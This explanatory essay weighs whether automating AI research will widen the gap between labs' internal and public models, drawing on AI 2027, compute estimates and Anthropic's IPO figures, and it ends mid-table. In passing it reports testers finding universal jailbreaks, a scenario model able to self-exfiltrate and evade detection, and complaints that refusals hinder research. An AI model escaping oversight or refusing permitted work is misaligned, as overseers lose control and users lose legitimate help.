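# Whether automating AI research will widen the gap between internal and public AI models

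## What internal and public models are, and what the gap between them means

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies sell access to their models and also use them in their own work, usually well before anyone outside can. This use is called internal deployment, and it includes writing code, running experiments and, increasingly, building the next models. A public release makes a model available to almost anyone who pays or signs up, while a limited release gives access only to selected outside organisations.

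Public and restricted releases can be similar, as two products that Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026 show. Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale to everyone. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model at the same price with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers. Four days before the launch, METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risk, published an assessment of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment covers three then-unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Fable 5.2 may be one of them.

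Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems that are available exclusively to the company developing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does "privileged tasks", work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use the same model. Under the exclusive definition, a model that rewrites a lab's training code stops counting once it goes on sale, even if the lab uses it exactly as before. So it makes more sense to include any use by the developer's own staff and automated systems. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that exclusive access can be temporary, with the model reaching customers later, or permanent.

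### From the training run to the customer

A model starts with pre-training, the main training run. Developers use thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a network with a vast number of adjustable parameters to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model works by trial and error and gets a reward when it passes a test. They may also train a smaller, cheaper model on the large one's outputs, a technique called distillation.

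Staff start using a model before it is finished. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots (saved copies of the model) during late-stage training of Claude Opus 4.6, and use broadened over time, according to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour. Charnock and colleagues quote a similar remark by Anthropic about Mythos, a later model. So there is usually no single day on which a model arrives inside the company, and anyone measuring the delay between internal use and public release has to decide when "use" became serious.

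Safety testing overlaps with this early use. The developer checks whether the model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives people or games its tests. It also builds safeguards such as classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Outsiders do some of the testing. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

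A limited release may come next, then a public release. Many models skip the limited stage, and sometimes both releases happen on the same day, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Some delay is therefore normal. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue for far more oversight of internal systems, but they consider the months of testing and refinement before a release a good thing. They add that security firms could use the new model during this time to fix weaknesses before attackers get access to it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, when models could do little AI research, so the existence of a gap is weak evidence that automation is widening it. A growing gap would be stronger evidence, but people measure the gap in different ways.

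### Months, ability and speed of work

The release delay is the time between a model's first serious internal use and its public release. It is a number of months.

The capability gap is the difference between what the best internal model and the best public model can do at a given time. A researcher with access to both could express it in points on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

Uplift is how many times faster a person or organisation does a kind of work with a given model than without AI. The uplift gap is the ratio of the uplift insiders get from the best internal model to the uplift outsiders get from the best public one. If insiders work three times as fast as they would without AI and outsiders work twice as fast, the uplift gap is 1.5.

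These measures are easy to confuse, as when someone says "they're only four months ahead" to mean that the gap is small, but the gap in months can stay the same while all the other measures change. The invented figures below are for a developer that releases every model exactly four months after its staff begin using it.

| | Release delay | Progress per year | Capability gap | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift | Uplift gap |
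|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 months | 15 points | 5 points | 2× | 1.6× | 1.25 |
| Later | 4 months | 30 points | 10 points | 6× | 3× | 2 |

The developer has not become any more secretive. Its models improve twice as fast, so four months now hold twice as many points.

The uplift figures cannot be calculated from the points alone. Five extra points might let a model that needed close supervision work alone overnight, or they might reflect only harder olympiad problems and not affect anyone's work. A single score also doesn't capture everything. Delaney and Acharya note that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. That is a large gap in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence of how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were in other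 areas, such as writing software.

An uplift gap can also open with no capability gap at all. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post concerned mostly with outside safety researchers, lists five reasons why outsiders may have worse access than staff:

- The developer never releases the model.
- The developer releases it late.
- Safeguards bind outsiders but not staff.
- Prices or rate limits keep outsiders from using it as heavily as staff do.
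- Staff can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own tasks) and customers can't.

Safeguards, prices and missing tools can all slow outsiders even when they have the same model as insiders. The post's author expected safeguards to matter little. Some researchers who replied were more concerned, and one reported that refusals were already hindering a broad range of work.

The release delay is the easiest of these quantities to observe and probably the least informative. Outsiders can often work it out from announcements and system cards. Measuring the capability gap takes test results from a model they cannot use, and measuring the uplift gap takes knowledge of how fast people inside the company work. METR got unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.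 But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

### What it means to automate AI research

AI researchers pick an idea, design an experiment, write the code, run it on many chips, read the results and decide what to try next. AI research automation means that AI systems do part or all of this work, along with building and training the new models that come out of it.

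*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described much the same path toward automated AI research, which the paper divides into stages. During the research speed-up, AI tools make each researcher faster, but the pace still depends on how quickly people can check the output. During collaboration, AI systems carry out whole sub-tasks, such as comparing two training methods, while people decide the overall direction. In full-loop automation, the systems run complete research cycles by themselves, which would include choosing what to try.

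Anthropic has already gone through the early part of this path. For years, its engineers copied and pasted code that its model Claude suggested. In 2025 Claude began to run code, and in 2026 it began to work alone for longer stretches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024.

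Anthropic itself says its engineers are almost certainly not eight times as productive, since lines of code measure quantity over quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone in every model he tried. He labels this his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

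A company's progress doesn't rise in proportion to its researchers' output, because more ideas and more code still compete for the same chips. Research acceleration is the factor by which a developer's rate of capability progress has risen over an earlier baseline, and it can differ greatly from the gain in researchers' productivity. According to The Indian Express's report on METR's assessment, Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a self-report about the newest model and the second averages over a year in which staff mostly had weaker ones, but they show that "AI has sped up research" can mean very different things.

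METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic and that much of the gain from AI comes from using it as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. The furthest stage of automating AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human contribution.

### Ahead of the public, ahead of rivals

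A lab can be ahead of the public without being ahead of its rivals, and vice versa. If two labs finish equally strong models in the same month and both hold them back for half a year, their customers are six months behind, but neither lab leads the other. If one lab builds a model that no competitor can match and sells it immediately, it has no lead over the public but may have a large lead over its rivals' own models.

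Arguments about secrecy can concern a company's lead over other companies or its lead over the public. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic between companies, in which the one with the best automated researchers improves fastest and pulls further ahead. The worry that auditors, legislators and everyone else will not know what AI can do is about the lead over the public, and it would remain even if five labs were equally advanced.

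When a lab releases its best model, its lead over the public narrows, and its lead over rivals may narrow too, since researchers at competing labs can then use the model. A trailing lab is better placed than most outsiders because it can use its own internal model or the leader's public one, whichever is stronger. Several companies sell models to the public, so the gap can also shrink without the leader doing anything. If Anthropic has the best public model and Google releases a better one, the gap between Anthropic's internal model and the best public model shrinks.

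### What is in dispute

The question is whether automating AI research would itself widen the gap between internal and public models, or whether the gap might widen at the same time for other reasons. Automation could widen it by speeding up progress, so that the same delay before release leaves public models further behind. It could also make a model more valuable to its developer as a researcher than as a product, which would give the developer a reason to keep it internal.

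The ability that makes a model a good researcher tends to come with others, such as the ability to break into networks. A lab or a government may hold a model back because of those other abilities, and from outside this looks the same as holding it back for its research value. Labs were already facing this problem by late 2026. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. In that account, the motive is fear of what the models might do after release, and research secrecy is barely a factor. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Before blaming automation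 for a withheld model, one would want some reason to think that the company would have released it if it had been useless for AI research.

Informed people disagree about whether labs will release their best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in 2025, half expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company. Some people think developers will keep their best models internal because a model that speeds up research is worth more to them in use than on sale, and selling it would help competitors. Others think companies will have to release their models before long because they need to keep raising money and competing for customers. Still others expect governments and safety concerns to limit releases, whatever the companies prefer. Some expect labs to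 sell smaller or restricted versions and keep the full model for themselves. Faster progress could also widen the gap even if no lab changes its release policy.

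## The case that developers will keep their best models for their own research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for expecting labs to keep their best models to themselves. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess and one of many possible futures. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI-driven research starts to change the trends they were extrapolating.

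### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is selling a model called Agent-0 in late 2025 and finishing Agent-1. It built Agent-1 mainly to help with AI research, because it wants to outpace both China and its American competitors. By early 2026, staff using Agent-1 are making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI. Algorithmic progress means finding better training methods, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. Several competitors then release models as good as Agent-0, including one that is open-weight (anyone can download and run it), and OpenBrain responds by putting Agent-1 on sale. Late in the year, when competitors again seem to be catching up, it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper.

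In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain stops releasing its best model in January 2027. The latest Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and the new Agent-2 triples it. The safety team also finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped and wanted to. OpenBrain cites the danger and keeps the model in-house. AI 2027 presents this as a pretext, putting "dangers" and "responsibly" in scare quotes and adding that the company really wants "to focus on internal AI R&D". Only the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The spies steal the model in February.

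In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it and expects to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future, so its safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse by customers. In July, trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task) and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper and still better than OpenBrain's typical employee. Outside the company, only a few allied governments get access to the full Agent-3, and that access is limited. In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. The public first learns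 of it in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo.

| Date | Best internal model | Pace of algorithmic progress | Best OpenBrain model on sale | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, in development | – | Agent-0 | 3–9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | Agent-1 | Some match Agent-0 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Agent-1 | China steals Agent-2 a month later |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× | Agent-1 | – |
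| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10× | Agent-1 | American rivals about six months behind |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25× | Agent-3-mini | China two months behind |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× | Agent-3-mini | China two months behind |

If outsiders could get as much out of Agent-1 as OpenBrain did, the uplift gap would be a factor of 1.5 in January 2027, 2 in March and 5 in June, with no new model going on sale during that time. The lead over China shrinks from about six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, but at 25 times the normal pace, two months of work would produce about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

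Each time OpenBrain releases a model, competitors have caught up or nearly caught up. So Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree with their opponents that competition forces releases. The two sides disagree about how long that pressure takes to build once research is automated, and about whether the company must then sell its best model or can sell a weaker one.

The scenario also has OpenBrain selling its strongest finished model throughout 2026, so that year's many releases don't count against the scenario. Its dates may well slip. According to notes added later, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

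A better test is whether real labs still release new models once their research has sped up as much as OpenBrain's has when it withholds Agent-2. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is then three times as fast, which would roughly double the overall pace if computing power grows as usual. Anthropic had sped up by about that much in October 2026, when benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, and it put Fable 5.2 on public sale the next month. The two speedups are measured against different baselines, and Anthropic may have stronger models that it isn't selling, but this is some evidence that real companies keep releasing models for longer than OpenBrain does.

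### Worth more in the lab than on sale

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, start from the premise that AI researchers are AI companies' scarcest and most expensive resource. A company whose models could do AI research might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think that income from selling access might "quickly pale in comparison" with what the company could gain by using the model itself, especially if its goal is AGI. They cite OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose median estimate for the full automation of his own job was 2029. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and infer that it will very likely never release any intermediate models.

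Companies that do sell models also value them for research. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. According to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

A company can value a model enormously for research and still sell it, because it can copy the model and do both at once. The comparison between research value and sale price only matters if selling takes something away from the research. The two most obvious ways it could do so are by shrinking the company's lead over its rivals and by using chips that the research needs.

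If a lab wants better research so that it can sell a better model next year, it only has reason to delay selling this year's model, because it must sell something at some point. The case for never selling depends on an eventual reward far larger than any product revenue along the way. Stix and colleagues assume such a reward. In their "winner takes all" race, the first company to reach AGI might gain an advantage that nobody could overcome, so companies may have no reason to release a highly capable model before then.

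The phrase comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses it in a different sense. In the quoted passage, training a model costs a fortune but answering one more query costs a few cents, so the leading company can serve a huge number of users cheaply and capture the market. It wins by selling to as many people as possible. The claim that a company could win by keeping its model to itself needs separate support, mostly from the idea that better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

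### Giving rivals the tool

Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give competitors the same tools that could accelerate its own research. They expect companies to have a stronger incentive to withhold these tools as models approach human level at technical work, and they think some important systems may never reach the public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading lab and its rival have equally good staff and the same number of chips. The leader's new model triples the rate of its algorithmic progress, and the rival's own best model doubles the rival's rate. If the leader keeps its model to itself for a year, it makes 36 months of ordinary progress while the rival makes 24, so its lead grows by 12 months of ordinary progress. If it sells access and the rival's researchers use the model, both labs make 36 months of progress and the lead doesn't grow. The leader has then given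 up that gain in exchange for the rival's usage fees. But if the rival's own model already speeds up its progress 2.8 times, withholding adds only about two and a half months to the lead.

Rivals can also learn from any model that answers their questions, through a process called distillation. They open an account, send in hard problems, save the answers and train their own model on them. Dean (2025) guesses in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, that a leading lab uses about a fifth of its computing power to generate training data with its own models. A rival that could buy similar data from a stronger model would need less computing power for this, and might get better data than it could make itself.

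*AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that access to a model would be enough for a rival to keep up. In its scenario, a Chinese company steals the complete Agent-2 model from OpenBrain, which is far more than any customer gets. Months later, the company is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The more automated research depends on chips, the less a rival gains from the model alone. A developer can also refuse to sell to a handful of competitors and still sell to millions of other customers, though it may struggle to catch a competitor that uses someone else's account.

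Delaney and Acharya's real example differs a little from their argument. Google's engineers use "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data and keeps internal. A tool like that could be more useful to Google than to anyone else, and selling it could expose Google's code. Google would therefore have reason to keep it internal even if it were no better in general than the models on sale.

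### Keeping quiet

Kokotajlo adds political motives in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. He predicts that the leaders of a project that reached AGI would try to keep it secret for longer, while using it to build even more powerful systems. They would fear a public backlash, expect competitors to race harder, and privately worry about being shut down. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. Automated research would also make a secret easier to keep, because fewer people would be involved.

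These motives could apply even if selling the model used none of the developer's chips and didn't help rivals. But they are reasons to hide that a model exists, and a company can withhold a model openly. Anthropic, for example, advertises Mythos 5.2 but sells it only to organisations it has vetted. By late 2026, labs were also telling the public a good deal about models they hadn't released, as when Anthropic let METR assess three of them.

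Kokotajlo has become less convinced that secrecy helps against rivals. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. A lab leader who agreed with him would have less to gain from secrecy. In a footnote, Kokotajlo says secrecy also wouldn't work if companies could only train AGI in ways that are hard to conceal, such as continuous learning from millions of customers, but he didn't expect this in the next few years. He wants companies to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.

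### Chips for customers or chips for research

Chips cannot run experiments while they are serving customers. Automation makes this conflict worse because it produces more ideas and code to test on the same chips. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, partly because they are short of chips for experiments.

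Dean estimates how a leading company would respond. He measures computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. He calls his figures for the split a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
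| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Running the automated researchers takes only 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. The share used for experiments grows from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, while the share for training runs falls by 20 percentage points and the share for customers by 15. Dean expects the company to delay its frontier releases in 2027 because the models are so productive internally, and at the end of the forecast it does not sell its best model. The company grows so fast that the number of chips serving customers still increases, from about 1.1 million to nearly 2 million, while the number used for experiments increases from about 240,000 to more than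 5 million.

Published estimates of how AI companies split their computing power are patchy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split at roughly half and half. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses half-year figures from Anthropic's prospectus.

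| Company and period | Share of computing spent on serving customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% |

The share going to customers rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's latest share is close to the 28% that Dean forecast for 2026, but the company didn't get there by withdrawing models from sale. Its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, and it earned far more per dollar of computing than before.

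Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough estimate of how much research computing a lab would gain by turning customers away. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. If it had refused every paying customer and given their chips to research, it would have had at most 40% more computing power for research and lost $16.3 billion in revenue. OpenAI, which split its computing evenly between customers and research in 2025, could have doubled its research computing in the same way.

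If Anthropic had moved only a quarter of those chips, research would have gained $0.6 billion worth of computing, an increase of about 10%. The company would have lost around $4.1 billion in revenue, or about $2.7 billion after the costs of serving, partner fees and marketing. At the same prices, $2.7 billion would rent four and a half times as many chips as the company would have moved. So if there are chips to rent, a lab that wants more research computing should serve its customers and spend the profit on renting them.

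In 2026 extra chips were often unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power, and that it runs its chips as one shared pool for all purposes. It linked its recent gains to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Thezvi reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a few billion more in sales would hardly have brought in extra chips that quarter. Epoch AI also found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

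These figures are good evidence that labs value research very highly. Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving and had customers waiting, yet it put about two-thirds of its computing into research, training and internal use. Some of that may be for technical reasons, since not every chip suits both research and serving, and the last customer may pay less than the average one. Still, the company seems to think a dollar of research computing is worth several dollars of immediate sales, which is most of what holders of this view claim about incentives. The figures don't show that Anthropic would refuse to sell a finished model, because much of the research earns money through the models it sells later.

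The shortage is also less severe over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Prices for chip time had risen by about 30% in 2026, but the two companies could outbid other users. Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. By the article's calculation, if the top two labs keep growing a third faster than the world's supply, their share could double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could no longer get many more chips by outbidding others, and would find it much harder to avoid choosing between customers and research.

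### What has to be true

The argument holds only if the model speeds up research a great deal and selling it would put the developer's own research at a disadvantage. Selling it would do so if chips are scarce or if rivals benefit from access.

The argument fails if the model speeds up research only slightly, because the lab would be giving up billions in revenue for little in return. The speedup has to be measured across the whole organisation, and it has to be well above what rivals can get from their own models or others on the market.

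If chips are plentiful, serving customers pays for research, and a lab's only reason to withhold its best model is the fear of helping rivals. If chips are scarce and rivals don't matter, the lab has reason to raise prices, limit usage or sell a smaller model that needs fewer chips, as OpenBrain does with its mini versions. But it has no reason to refuse a customer who will pay more than the chips are worth in research. So scarcity alone makes the best model expensive or delays its release, but probably doesn't keep it off the market for good.

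Anyone who expects labs to withhold models altogether therefore relies most on the premise that selling them would help rivals, which also has the least direct evidence. If competitors have models that are nearly as good, or too few chips to use a better one, the developer loses little by selling. Anthropic worries about helping other developers, which is why it redacted so much of METR's assessment, but it put Fable 5.2 on public sale days later. It seems to think competitors would gain more from learning its methods than from using its product.

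## The case that revenue needs and competition will force release

A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up whatever customers would have paid for it. People who expect labs to keep releasing argue that no lab can afford this for long. Labs have promised to buy chips for years to come and can only pay for them if sales keep growing. Customers who can't get a better model from one lab will also buy it from another. The strongest version of the argument rests on a premise from the other side, that a shortage of chips for experiments limits automated research. If that is right, a lab that sells its best model can spend the income on more experiments than a lab that doesn't, and after a few years it may do better research even though its rivals can buy the same model.

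### Paying for chips years ahead

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years in advance, before it knows how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that by early November the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Thezvi quotes a report that most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled.

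A lab could wait and rent chips when it needs them, but this costs much more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

Long compute contracts are cheaper but riskier, because most customers pay only for what they use, while the lab owes its suppliers whether or not customers use the chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements. The company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly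 strong* (2026). Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion.

The table combines Rijo's figures with earlier revenue figures from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and OpenAI figures from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). American rules require a company's prospectus to include audited yearly accounts, but its quarterly accounts can be unaudited. OpenAI is not publicly listed, and its figures come from an unnamed person who told Reuters what the company had told investors.

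| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company figure, unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company figure, unaudited |
| Anthropic's commitments, November 2026 | $895.4 billion | Company figure |
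| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $70 billion | Unnamed source, projection |

Anthropic needs more revenue because it has contracts that it can honour only if it grows several times larger. It isn't short of money yet. It had $131 billion on hand in June, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

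Google and Meta are under less pressure to release models because they can pay for AI out of advertising, while Anthropic earns almost everything from its models. A lab inside a large company could therefore hold a model back at less risk. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that both companies are raising money for data centres, so they also have investors to convince.

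### What Anthropic's investors bought

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to list on a stock exchange. It sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, with about $79.4 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The shares closed at about $97. The Paypers values the company at $1.8 trillion at that price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. That is about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, which only makes sense if investors expect enormous growth.

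Prospective buyers had already reacted to slower growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances later that month. Some of the fall may have other causes, as estimates fell again in November when technology shares dropped.

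A lab that withheld its best model and grew more slowly as a result could expect to raise less money on worse terms. Anthropic makes a similar point to investors about falling behind, saying that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

But Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that it may delay models. It says that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors, and that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. It discloses that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. It also says that in June 2026, after the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it switched both models off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions, and it warns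 that this could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

All these delays are due to safety, security or government orders. None is an announcement that Anthropic will keep a model for its own research, even though the company also tells investors that AI may "imminently" speed up its progress enough to count as dramatic acceleration under its safety policy. Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests they will tolerate some delay or don't expect much of it.

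Shareholders also can't order Anthropic to release anything. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Investors can still influence the company through what they will pay for its next shares or bonds, and Anthropic will need their money again if its revenue falls short of its commitments.

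Competition has already changed Anthropic's policy once. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that such one-sided promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge was more about developing models than selling them, but Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a lab with strong reasons to hold back worries about doing so alone.

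### How customers move

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. To switch models, a programmer points the software at a different one, tests it and adjusts the instructions. Some businesses use a router, a program that sends each task to whichever model suits it best, so their spending can move without anyone rewriting anything.

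Switching does take some work. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that older Claude models accepted, so even an upgrade from the same company can require code changes. But a few large buyers have a lot at stake and have the resources to do the work. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. No long contract fixed their spending, so they could raise it quickly and could cut it just as quickly.

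On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still got nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Developers seem to have moved cheap, high-volume work to open-weight models within months and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered.

A lab's newest model is particularly valuable. Morningstar estimates that the price of processing text has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. For short prompts, Anthropic charges 80 times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model. A lab that stops releasing better models has to sell its existing ones at prices that rivals keep pushing down.

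Yeni Şafak also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers usually upgrade when a new model appears, but many would have kept using the old one otherwise, so the figure does not imply that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months. It shows how quickly customers move to a better model, and they could do the same when a rival releases one.

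Thezvi thinks this is part of what happened in the third quarter. Over the summer, users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and Anthropic's growth slowed. Another possible cause he mentions is that businesses use less AI at that time of year. In late October he thought Opus 5.5 had clearly put Anthropic ahead again, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

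### Ten days in November

GPT-6.2 came out about three weeks later, at the end of an unusually busy period. TecAdmin lists these releases with dates and prices from the developers' announcements. Prices are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that developers use to measure usage, with the input price first and the output price second.

| Date | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|
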